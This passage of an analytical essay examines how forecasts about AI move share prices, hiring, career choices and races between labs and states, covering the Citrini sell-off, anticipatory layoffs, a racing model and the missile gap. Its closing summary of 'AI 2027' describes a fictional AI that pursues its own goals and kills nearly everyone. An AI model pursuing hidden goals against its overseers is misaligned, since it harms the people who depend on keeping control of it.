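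On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7%. DoorDash fell 6.6% and Mastercard 5.8%. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) noted that the losses were heaviest in the sectors the scenario described. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

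But there was other news around that Monday. On Saturday President Trump had said he would set temporary tariffs of 15% on imports, up from the 10% he had announced the day before. Choe (2026) put the tariffs first in his account of the day, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*. Anthropic had a new tool that searches software for security flaws, and the company also announced that Claude could automate much of the work of modernising programs in COBOL, an old language that IBM earns money from maintaining. The table combines Choe's figures with those in Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*.

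| Company | Fall on February 23 | What reporters linked it to |
|---|---|---|
| American Express | 7.2% | fear that AI would reduce spending by high earners |
| Capital One | 8.8% | the same fear |
| KKR | 8.9% | its stakes in software companies, after another fund restricted withdrawals |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | Anthropic's security tool |
| IBM | 13.1% | Anthropic's COBOL announcement |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | heavy snow |
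| Novo Nordisk | 16.4% | a disappointing drug trial |

IBM's fall was the largest in the Dow. TheStreet treated it as a reaction to something concrete, separate from the essay, which seems right. Like the model releases in Andrews and Farboodi's study, the trigger was news about what AI can do. The essay is a much better explanation for the falls in American Express and Capital One, since Citrini had named both companies and described the mechanism that traders reportedly feared.

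The timing of the fall within the day doesn't show whether tariffs or the essay was the main cause. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers, was surprised that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose before fears about AI took hold. Traders had known about the tariffs since Saturday, so if tariffs were the main cause, one would expect most of the fall at the opening. But traders could also have read the essay on Sunday, and perhaps it took them a few hours to see that others were taking it seriously.

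An essay with no new facts may have moved share prices because investors expected each other to sell. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, pointed out that the essay contained only opinion, and compared it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners who were already uneasy. An investor who thinks the scenario is nonsense may still sell DoorDash on Monday if she expects others to sell it on Tuesday, just as a depositor may join the queue outside a sound bank. The Financial Times, as quoted by Fortune (2026), wrote that blog posts could now move shares, "or at least where people think that they do". That difference matters less than it seems if enough traders hold this belief and act on it.

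James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, was also surprised. He told Bloomberg that he wouldn't have made the essay free to read if he had known that shares would react, according to Fahrutdinov's *"Alchemist" who earned 200%*. He thought it had focused worries that investors already had. He had not bet against DoorDash, American Express or the software company ServiceNow, and his model portfolio held Nvidia and Alphabet, so the essay was probably not an attempt to profit from a panic.

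Economists mostly thought the scenario was wrong. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a reply by Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities. Flight noted that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year. He also argued that price changes would slow the loop. If companies tried to replace office workers that quickly, their demand would drive up the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks. And when AI makes production cheaper, prices fall and customers can afford more. Tyler Cowen made a similar point about prices, and *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (The Irish Times, 2026) quoted the economics blogger Noah Smith dismissing the essay as a scary bedtime story. Krugman allowed one exception. AI could cause a recession if the people and firms who lost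 from it were so deep in debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs, but he saw no evidence of that.

These replies are about whether the scenario could happen, not whether publishing it made it more likely. The essay's dates complicate the second question. In the memo, the S&P 500 first rises to nearly 8,000 in October 2026. The index closed at about 6,838 on the Monday after publication, so it needed to rise another 17% to match. An investor who believed the whole memo would have held her shares until the autumn. By selling in February, investors moved prices towards the lower level the memo describes for 2028 and further from the peak it describes for 2026.

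The effect on the wider economy was probably tiny. *People are getting fake news on their phones* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that a 10% fall in share prices, if it lasted through the second quarter, would take about half a percentage point off US growth in 2026. If the effect is proportional, a lasting 1% fall would take off about 0.05 points, even assuming the essay caused all of that Monday's fall. By Tuesday the index was down less than 2% over the month.

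The episode's effect on AI development is even less clear. The shares that fell belonged mainly to companies that AI might damage. In the essay, such companies respond to falling share prices by cutting staff and buying more AI, and real companies under pressure from shareholders might do the same. The essay would then have sped up AI adoption by frightening people about it. But a company whose shares have fallen 8% may also find it harder to raise money for anything, including AI. Nobody has shown whether either effect occurred.

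### When a warning improves the thing it warned about

Influence can also make a good forecaster look bad. Suppose four AI startups are looking for money, and their expected returns are 20%, 10%, 4% and −10%, an average of 6%. An investor with Warren Buffett's reputation warns that AI startups will give poor returns. Many investors withdraw in response, leaving venture funds with only enough money for two startups. If the funds are competent, they choose the best two, and the average expected return rises to 15%.

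The warning was correct when the investor gave it, and it defeated itself by being believed. People who look at the record later will see a famous investor who predicted poor returns just before a good year. They may then ignore the next warning, which is a mistake, because the investor had judged the original four startups correctly. (If this happened often enough, investors would learn to expect the recovery, and the effect should shrink.)

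The same warning was self-fulfilling in another respect, since it reduced investment in AI. It may have delayed some capabilities a little, though the startups that lost their funding were the least promising. A forecast about AI investment can be self-fulfilling in one respect but not in another, because a single announcement can move share prices and spending in one direction and the return on investment in the other. This is especially likely with warnings of an AI bubble, because a bubble that investors abandon early leaves fewer empty data centres behind.

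An optimistic forecast from the same investor would have the opposite problem. If he buys shares in an AI company, others copy him and the price goes up, which seems to prove him right. The price stays up only if the company eventually earns enough to justify it.

### Capital spending and the charge of hype

Scholars in the sociology of expectations, a branch of the study of technology, treat predictions about a new technology partly as attempts to attract resources. A bold promise brings in money for laboratories and jobs that depend on it, which gives the people who work there good reason to repeat it. On this view, AI leaders predict AGI within a few years at least partly because such predictions attract capital. Some critics call these predictions "deep hype", meaning promises so sweeping and long-range that they can keep a technology looking urgent through many smaller disappointments.

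Forecasts of AI capability clearly drive some investment, but it is harder to say how much of the spending they explain. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their plans for 2026 total as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*.

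As a rough calculation, suppose that everything the companies buy wears out after five years and that they want a return of 10% a year. To recover $740 billion, they would need about $195 billion a year in profit, before counting the cost of the equipment, for five years. If they spent the same amount every year, then after five years they would have five generations of equipment in use and would need nearly $1 trillion a year. That overstates what they need, because buildings last much longer than chips and some of the spending has nothing to do with AI. Still, even $195 billion is nearly twice the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as of July, and revenue is a good deal larger than profit, so the companies must be expecting a lot of growth.

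Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter use an economic model to make this kind of inference. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the Wachters argue in a 2026 paper that the level of AI capital spending, together with industry forecasts, implies expectations of high GDP growth, with a great deal of uncertainty. Because the forecasts are an input to the model, if the industry inflates them to attract capital, some of the inflation will carry over into the model's estimate of the growth investors expect.

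People who reject the charge of hype usually argue that revenue and the measured abilities of current models are enough to justify the spending. A cloud company can also see how much computing power its customers are ordering, which is a better guide to next year's demand than any prediction of AGI.

Some evidence also suggests that the dates themselves are not mainly sales talk. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have no data centres to finance and want the industry to slow down, yet they expect powerful AI about as soon as the company leaders do. Hassabis runs a laboratory that its parent company funds, and his dates are also short. But the superforecasters have nothing to sell either, and they expect AGI much later. People can therefore arrive at short dates without a financial motive, but this doesn't show that the motive has no effect on those who have one.

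The strong version of the hype theory is hard to test because it fits almost any outcome. A supporter could say that the promises attracted the money that built AGI if it arrives in 2029, or that they were hype if it doesn't. A more useful version would make specific predictions that could turn out to be false, such as that company leaders move their AGI forecasts earlier in the months before they raise money, or that leaders who depend on outside investors give earlier dates than those who don't.

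### How to isolate the effect of a forecast

A first step would be to repeat Andrews and Farboodi's study with forecasts in place of releases. Researchers could list the days on which well-known forecasters published new dates, leave out any day close to a release, and see how the shares of AI companies moved in the following hours. If a share typically moves 2% a day for unrelated reasons and a forecast moves it by 0.5%, they would need about 125 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. If comparing each share with that of a similar company halved the unrelated movement, they would need about 31.

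One could make the same comparison for the Citrini episode by matching each company named in the essay with a similar one that Citrini hadn't mentioned, and measuring how much further the named company's shares fell. Citadel's reply offers a check, because if opinion without news can push a share price down, a rebuttal from a respected firm should push it back up, and the named companies should gain the most.

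Even a large study of this kind would have trouble distinguishing the effect of an informed forecast from the effect of the evidence behind it. When Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward in November, they were reacting largely to METR's report of five days earlier. If shares had risen on the afternoon the new dates came out, investors might have been responding to those dates or reacting late to the report. To separate the two effects, a study would need forecasts that differ while the evidence behind them stays the same.

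Surveys supply such forecasts by accident. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, for instance, the two wordings of the question produced answers 17 years apart, and both numbers are honest summaries of what experts said. Researchers could recruit professional investors, show each investor one of the two numbers at random, and record how they then invest real money. Any difference between the groups would be the effect of the forecast, since neither group would know more about AI. Researchers should show everyone both numbers afterwards.

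This would measure only how forecasts affect investment, and the effect of investment on arrival dates would need a separate estimate. To combine the two, suppose that one group reads a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.7, and that the second group invests 10% more. If all investors reacted this way and effective compute rose by 10% as a result, the capability would arrive about two weeks sooner at 2024 growth rates. On Lifland's August forecast, that would add about 0.6 percentage points to the probability of arrival by a given date. Dividing this by the 40-point difference between the announced probabilities gives a slope of 0.015. The slope in the small example is 0.5, so a one-off rise in spending would produce it only if investors reacted more than thirty times as strongly.

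## Forecasts of AI, hiring and career choice

An employer can act on a forecast about AI more cheaply than an investor can, by leaving a vacancy unfilled. If she expects AI to do the work of a junior analyst in two years, she has less reason to spend those two years training one. The job then disappears whether or not the AI arrives, so employers who believe a forecast of job losses can make it come true.

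This is different from the claim that AI already does the work, though people often confuse the two. Suppose the line in the small example, 0.2 + 0.5*p*, now gives the probability that a company cuts its junior staff by a stated date, where *p* is the announced probability. Suppose also that the probability that AI can do their work by then is 0.3, whatever anyone announces. If a consultant announces 0.8 for both, the probability of cuts rises to 0.6 and the probability of the capability stays at 0.3. The cuts wouldn't prove that AI was ready, because in at least half of the cases where the company makes them, AI can't do the work.

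### Cuts made in anticipation

Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*, argued from a survey of executives that companies were cutting staff because of what AI might soon do. Their full report covers 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. HRTech Cube's *Study* reports that only 2% of the organisations had made large cuts tied to AI already in use, while nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of future gains. Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* adds that 60% had reduced headcount in anticipation, and quotes the report's conclusion that such reductions were thirty times as common as those that followed actual use.

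The factor of thirty is misleading because it compares all staff reductions made or planned in anticipation of AI with only the large cuts that followed its actual use. Neither figure includes small cuts that followed use, such as a company letting three people go after installing a chatbot.

The 60% is also hard to reconcile with McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations, but a year later only 14% reported that it had. Even so, 39% now expect reductions over the next year. Many respondents presumably have some say in staffing, so expecting job losses is evidently not enough to cause them, even within one's own organisation.

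Surveys of chief executives disagree even more. A survey by the consulting firm Mercer found that 99% expected AI-driven layoffs in the next two years (Gizmodo, *99% of CEOs Expect AI-Driven Layoffs in the Next Two Years*). A few months earlier, KPMG had found that more American chief executives expected to hire because of AI than to fire (Axios, *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds*, 2026). The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference, as it did with researchers' forecasts of when machines would outperform humans.

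Some companies have openly acted on their expectations of AI. The payments company Block cut nearly half its staff in February 2026 as a bet on where AI was heading, according to Harvard Business Review's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*. But companies can also use AI as an excuse, since investors would rather hear about AI than about weak sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that labour data don't support the number in its title. Some of those cuts may have been made because AI had replaced workers, some because companies expected it to, and others simply to save money, but counting press releases can't show how many there were of each.

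Anticipatory cuts can also be temporary. Human Resources Director cites a survey by the outplacement firm Careerminds in which nearly a third of employers had rehired for between 25% and 50% of the roles they had cut, and another 35.6% had rehired for more than half. A forecast of job losses that looks correct at first can therefore be wrong a year later. The cuts may even make AI less useful. A researcher who analysed millions of employee reviews argued in Fortune (2026) that layoffs attributed to AI turn the remaining staff against it, and that their attitude is one of the best predictors of whether AI makes a company more productive. If so, an optimistic forecast about AI could lead companies to make the job cuts it predicts, and those cuts could prevent the productivity gains it also predicts.

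Some hiring cuts follow the adoption of AI rather than a forecast about it. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the position was eliminated. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an AI agent had started checking documents. However, the companies were Anthropic customers interviewed about its own product, so they are more likely than most to have AI that works.

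Anthropic is an extreme case. Junior people made up 27% of its technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026, while the company tripled in size within a year, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents working under employees' direction were logging six hours for every hour an employee worked. This is strong evidence that AI is replacing workers. But Anthropic's managers can see the next model before anyone else, and some may be hiring for the work they expect it to leave for people.

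### What employment records can and can't separate

The best American evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew.

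The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. This fits replacement, but it fits anticipation just as well. Employers hire trainees for their value over the next several years, and an employer who doubts that value will stop hiring them long before she fires anyone. The table lists some observations that could distinguish the two explanations.

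| Observation | If AI already does the work | If employers expect it to |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer young hires and few layoffs | likely | likely |
| Less hiring at companies that don't use AI | unlikely | likely |
| Permanent hires fall more than temporary ones | no particular reason | likely |
| Output per worker rises as hiring falls | likely | unlikely at first |

One result in the American study is some evidence for replacement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations where people mostly have Claude do a task for them with those where they mostly use it to help. Youth employment fell in the first group, by about 10% for each standard deviation of extra automation, even after allowing for how much people in the occupation used Claude overall. Employers reacting only to headlines about AI would have had no obvious reason to distinguish between the two groups. But employers who see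 AI automate part of a job this year may well expect it to automate the rest next year, and they would stop hiring in the same occupations.

The French evidence is similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Among people aged 21 to 29, it fell 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

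That last comparison seems to bear directly on the second row of the table, but it would show no difference if companies without AI also froze hiring because they expected to have it soon. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list anticipation among the problems with comparing companies that adopt AI and companies that don't. Genre and Parpais describe such expectations in France, where some 7,000 surveyed firms reported limited gains from AI so far but expected it to reduce employment moderately within three years. Researchers could link those answers to each firm's later hiring. If the firms that expected much from AI but hardly used it cut their hiring most, that would be good evidence of anticipation.

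In Canada, the link between exposure to AI and falling hiring is weak. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline in hiring to AI or to forecasts of it. Morgan Frank and colleagues found that hiring for exposed entry-level jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, and that nearly half of the 16% decline reported in an earlier version of the American study had happened by June 2023 (summarised in Hamel and Zanini, *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, 2026). Companies could not have automated so many jobs so quickly. In principle, they could have cut hiring because they expected to automate jobs later, but few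 employers in early 2022 expected a chatbot to write their junior staff's reports. Rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom better explain that period.

These explanations fit the later years less well. In the ADP data, exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic, lost those points by November 2022, and then lost about 17 more. A correction should have stopped near the old level, but the decline went on for over three years. Adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate, but adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves it, from 18 points to 9. The study doesn't present any of these figures as AI's causal effect.

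### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and later a Nobel laureate, said that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought deep learning would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Hamel and Zanini call this a typical blunder. They point out that ten years later, the American College of Radiology described a lack of staff as the most serious problem facing radiology.

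Hinton's forecast might have been self-defeating if teaching hospitals had taken his advice in 2017. Fewer radiologists would have qualified in the early 2020s, and hospitals would now be short of the people he expected them not to need. The shortage might also have pushed hospitals to buy more AI, which would have helped the part of his forecast about machines come true.

But the hospitals didn't take the advice. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. The shortage arose because demand for scans grew faster than training did.

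Some students did take the forecast seriously. In a survey of Canadian medical students published in 2019, Gong and colleagues found that anxiety about AI stopped about one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice from considering it. Where applicants outnumber training places, however, such fears mostly change who trains and leave the number of radiologists the same. The forecast could have reduced supply there only by persuading the people who fund the places.

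So the forecast probably neither fulfilled nor defeated itself to any great extent. It was wrong about demand for a more ordinary reason, which is that reading images is only part of the job. Radiologists also plan treatment with colleagues, talk to patients and take legal responsibility. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. (Places might have grown faster still without his remark. A comparison with similar specialties after 2016 would give some idea of how much.)

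### Telling people their own risk

Researchers can randomly choose which ordinary workers hear a forecast, which nobody could do with Hinton's remark. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner did this in a representative German survey, published as *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (2023). Respondents on average underestimated how much of their occupation machines could do. Those who were told the actual estimate worried more about their professional future, and in the most automatable occupations their willingness to take further training rose by five percentage points.

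This is good evidence that a forecast changes plans, because the two groups differed only in what they had read. However, some of the people who said on the questionnaire that they were willing to train will never enrol. If others do and the training helps, they will be less likely to lose their livelihoods to automation, and the forecast will have been slightly self-defeating. But an employer who reads the same estimate may freeze hiring. The effect of a public forecast of job losses therefore depends on whether employers or workers react more strongly.

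The choice is harder for students, because they pick a subject about four years before they look for work. In October 2025 the Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments, found that undergraduate enrolment had fallen that autumn at 62% of the departments it surveyed. Forecasts that AI will write all software may have put students off, and so may the experience of friends who graduated and couldn't find a job, but enrolment figures don't show how much either contributed.

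If the fall continues, it could partly reverse the conditions that caused it. The economist Richard Freeman described this cycle among American engineers in the 1970s. When starting salaries were poor, students avoided engineering. Four years later fewer engineers graduated, so salaries recovered and students came back. Someone who enrols in computing in 2026 against the general advice may likewise find work more easily in 2030 than the advice suggested, unless AI has removed the demand by then.

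### Careers under short timelines

Forecasts of AGI bear most directly on people deciding whether to work on AI itself. A simple calculation shows why the date matters so much. Suppose a student can start work now and contribute one unit a year until AGI arrives in *T* years, or first spend *n* years on a doctorate and then contribute *k* units a year. Starting now yields *T* units and the doctorate yields *k*(*T* − *n*), so the doctorate is better only if

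*T* > *kn*/(*k* − 1).

A five-year doctorate that doubles a student's yearly output breaks even ten years after she starts it. If AGI is three years away, she should start work now, but if it arrives in 2050, the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, she should do the doctorate first.

She doesn't know which forecast is right. If she gives three years and 24 years an even chance each, starting now yields 13.5 units on average and the doctorate yields 19, even though there is an even chance that she never finishes it. The long timeline dominates the average because it contains most of the working years. The calculation changes if a year of work just before AGI matters more than a year at any other time, as many people in AI safety believe.

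Career advisers act on such forecasts. 80,000 Hours, which Todd co-founded, announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on AGI, partly because it thought AGI might arrive by 2030. That August, Forbes reported on students who had left Harvard and MIT for AI safety groups or AI companies because they expected AGI soon. Their belief may not have come from published forecasts, since anyone who used a good model in 2025 could have reached it unaided. High salaries also gave students a reason to leave.

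Even if forecasts do influence career choices, they could either hasten or delay the capability they predict. A researcher who joins an AI company to improve its models brings the capability slightly nearer. One who joins a safety group may have no effect on the date, or may delay it by finding a reason for caution. However, some safety research also makes models more useful and so easier to sell. Young people who hurry into the industry may not find jobs there if other companies cut junior hiring as Anthropic has.

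Training programmes for safety researchers could look for the effect of a prominent forecast such as *AI 2027*, which came out in early April 2025, by comparing the applications they received just before and after it. But OpenAI released its o3 model two weeks later, so the effects of the two would be hard to separate, as they would be in a study of share prices. Asking applicants which forecasts they had read and when they had decided to apply would help.

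## Forecasts of AI and racing between companies and states

A company that doubts a forecast of AGI by 2028 may still speed up if it thinks a rival is close to building it. OpenAI reported that in 2026 it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, famous in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). A mathematical project costs far less than training a larger model, so the episode shows only that OpenAI watches its rivals and can change course quickly.

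A belief about a rival's progress can drive a race even if it is false. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use his remark in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* to show how much can depend on a guess about a rival.

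### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of how such beliefs affect safety. It works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI.
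4. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. A large *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the team gains *se* each time it wins instead of a rival. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster. The gain and the loss balance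 when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its payoff if it wins. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, where the two payoffs are equal, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*. The larger its lead, the more careful the leader can be.

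In a third case, each team knows only its own capability, and teams with low capability take the most risk to compensate. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with *e* = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Importance of skill, *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
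| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. The last two columns differ because danger becomes rare at different rates as *μ* grows. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless team wins only if both teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare. When everything is public, the race is dangerous whenever the two teams are close, which becomes rare more slowly. With less enmity, the order of these two cases can reverse. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know everything.

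The public case also shows how a false estimate could raise the chance of disaster. With *e* = 1, a leader ahead by 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If a false report convinces it that its lead is only 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%, even though its rival is no closer.

In this model, a race makes AI more dangerous and presumably brings it sooner, but the model has no timeline, so it can't be used to estimate how much sooner.

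### When knowing more makes a race safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. In their version, a state with performance *k*₁ beats a rival with performance *k*₂ with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and *m* is how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and over 99% if *m* is 50.

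When capabilities are made public here, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut corners. If leads are very decisive, the second effect is larger and public information is more dangerous than private information, as Armstrong and colleagues had found for bitter rivals. When luck matters more, states that are close gain less from cutting corners, and public information is safer. The switch comes at *m* = 6 in the paper's main numerical comparison. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private information throughout, but no AI company is completely ignorant of its own models' capabilities.

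So it matters a great deal how decisive a lead in AI would be, and forecasters have views about that too. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project told a critic that AI will improve itself so quickly that a small lead in time will become a big gap in capability. A reader who accepts this has a reason to race even if she learns nothing new about her rivals, because she now thinks a small lead is worth more.

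Racing can also amplify other reactions to a forecast. Suppose that two companies each raise their effort by a fraction *r* of any rise in the other's. If a forecast first raises each company's effort by 1%, the rises they then copy from each other bring the total to 1/(1 − *r*) per cent. The rough estimate for investors who read forecasts gave the reaction function a slope of 0.015. With *r* = 0.5 that becomes 0.03. To get the slope of 0.5 in the small example, *r* would have to be 0.97, so that each company matched nearly everything the other did. That is hard to do while both are competing for the same scarce chips. (The calculation leaves out the possibility that a race persuades a company to hand its research over to AI sooner, which could matter more than spending.)

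### The missile gap

American beliefs about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s are the standard example of a false estimate that fed an arms race. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental missile, and a few weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A history by the CIA (1975) traces the controversy over these beliefs to a special estimate from that year. American intelligence judged in it that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might already be a crash programme.

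In late 1957 the CIA projected that the Soviet Union would have 100 missiles by 1960, and the Air Force projected 500. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department official, gives these figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* and adds that the Soviet Union never had more of these missiles deployed than the United States during the supposed gap.

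Several parties benefited from the high numbers. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. The Air Force had an interest in a larger missile force, and John F. Kennedy used the gap in his campaign for president. Thielmann thinks it is hard to reach firm conclusions about anyone's motives. Part of the error arose because, until January 1960, officials told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union *could* build, and people mistakenly compared that number with how many the United States planned to build.

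Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he needed only three or four weeks in early 1961 to conclude that the missile gap was in America's favour. By his recollection, the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. Yet in November 1962 he was recommending 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the United States bought them. This suggests that the false estimate was not the main cause of the build-up, since one would otherwise expect the build-up to slow once the estimate was corrected.

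McNamara explained that a missile ordered then would enter service five to seven years later, so he had to forecast what force the Soviet Union would have by then. He planned for what he called the "most probable worst case". The Air Force wanted 3,000 missiles, while Carl Kaysen, who worked on the National Security Council staff, thought perhaps 400 would be enough. McNamara conceded that Kaysen may have been right.

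Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the risky American build-up might not have happened if information about capabilities had been public. McNamara's account gives some reason to doubt this, because he bought the missiles even though he already believed that the United States was well ahead. He could not tell from a rival's current strength what it would have in six years. The false estimate may still have influenced the build-up through politics, since McNamara also remembered constant pressure from Congress to buy more missiles.

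By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and another 656 launchers on submarines, according to McNamara's 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*. McNamara came to think that the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one. If he was right, exaggerated forecasts of Soviet missiles helped create a large Soviet missile force several years after the predicted date. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to build, including their retreat over Cuba in 1962.

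### *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published a book-length series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that automated researchers could then compress ten years of progress into about one, so superintelligence might follow before the end of the decade. He also predicted that a single training cluster could cost more than a trillion dollars by 2030.

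Aschenbrenner urged AI companies to guard their secrets from China and to build their data centres in America or allied democracies, and he expected the US government to take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028. He thought the country needed a healthy lead so that it could slow down for safety at the critical moment. Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports part of this argument, since a leader's safety rises with its lead. But the argument assumes that China doesn't respond. If China speeds up in response to the same essays, both countries go faster and the gap may be no wider.

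Ivanka Trump publicly recommended the essays in September 2024, when she held no government post. Two months later the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner had proposed something similar, but that doesn't show that the commissioners took the idea from him. The US had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, twenty months before he published.

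The effect on investment is easier to document. Aschenbrenner started a fund named after the essays, with backing from Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison, and by the summer of 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Some investors therefore clearly acted on his views. But a fund like this mostly buys shares from other investors, which gives AI companies no new money directly.

### *AI 2027*

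*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. China steals one of its models, which narrows the American lead. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that their newest AI is pursuing goals of its own, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues because it fears China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops to build a safer system, and people keep control.

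The page says the scenario aims for predictive accuracy and is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues note that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. They emphatically deny doing this and add, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass".

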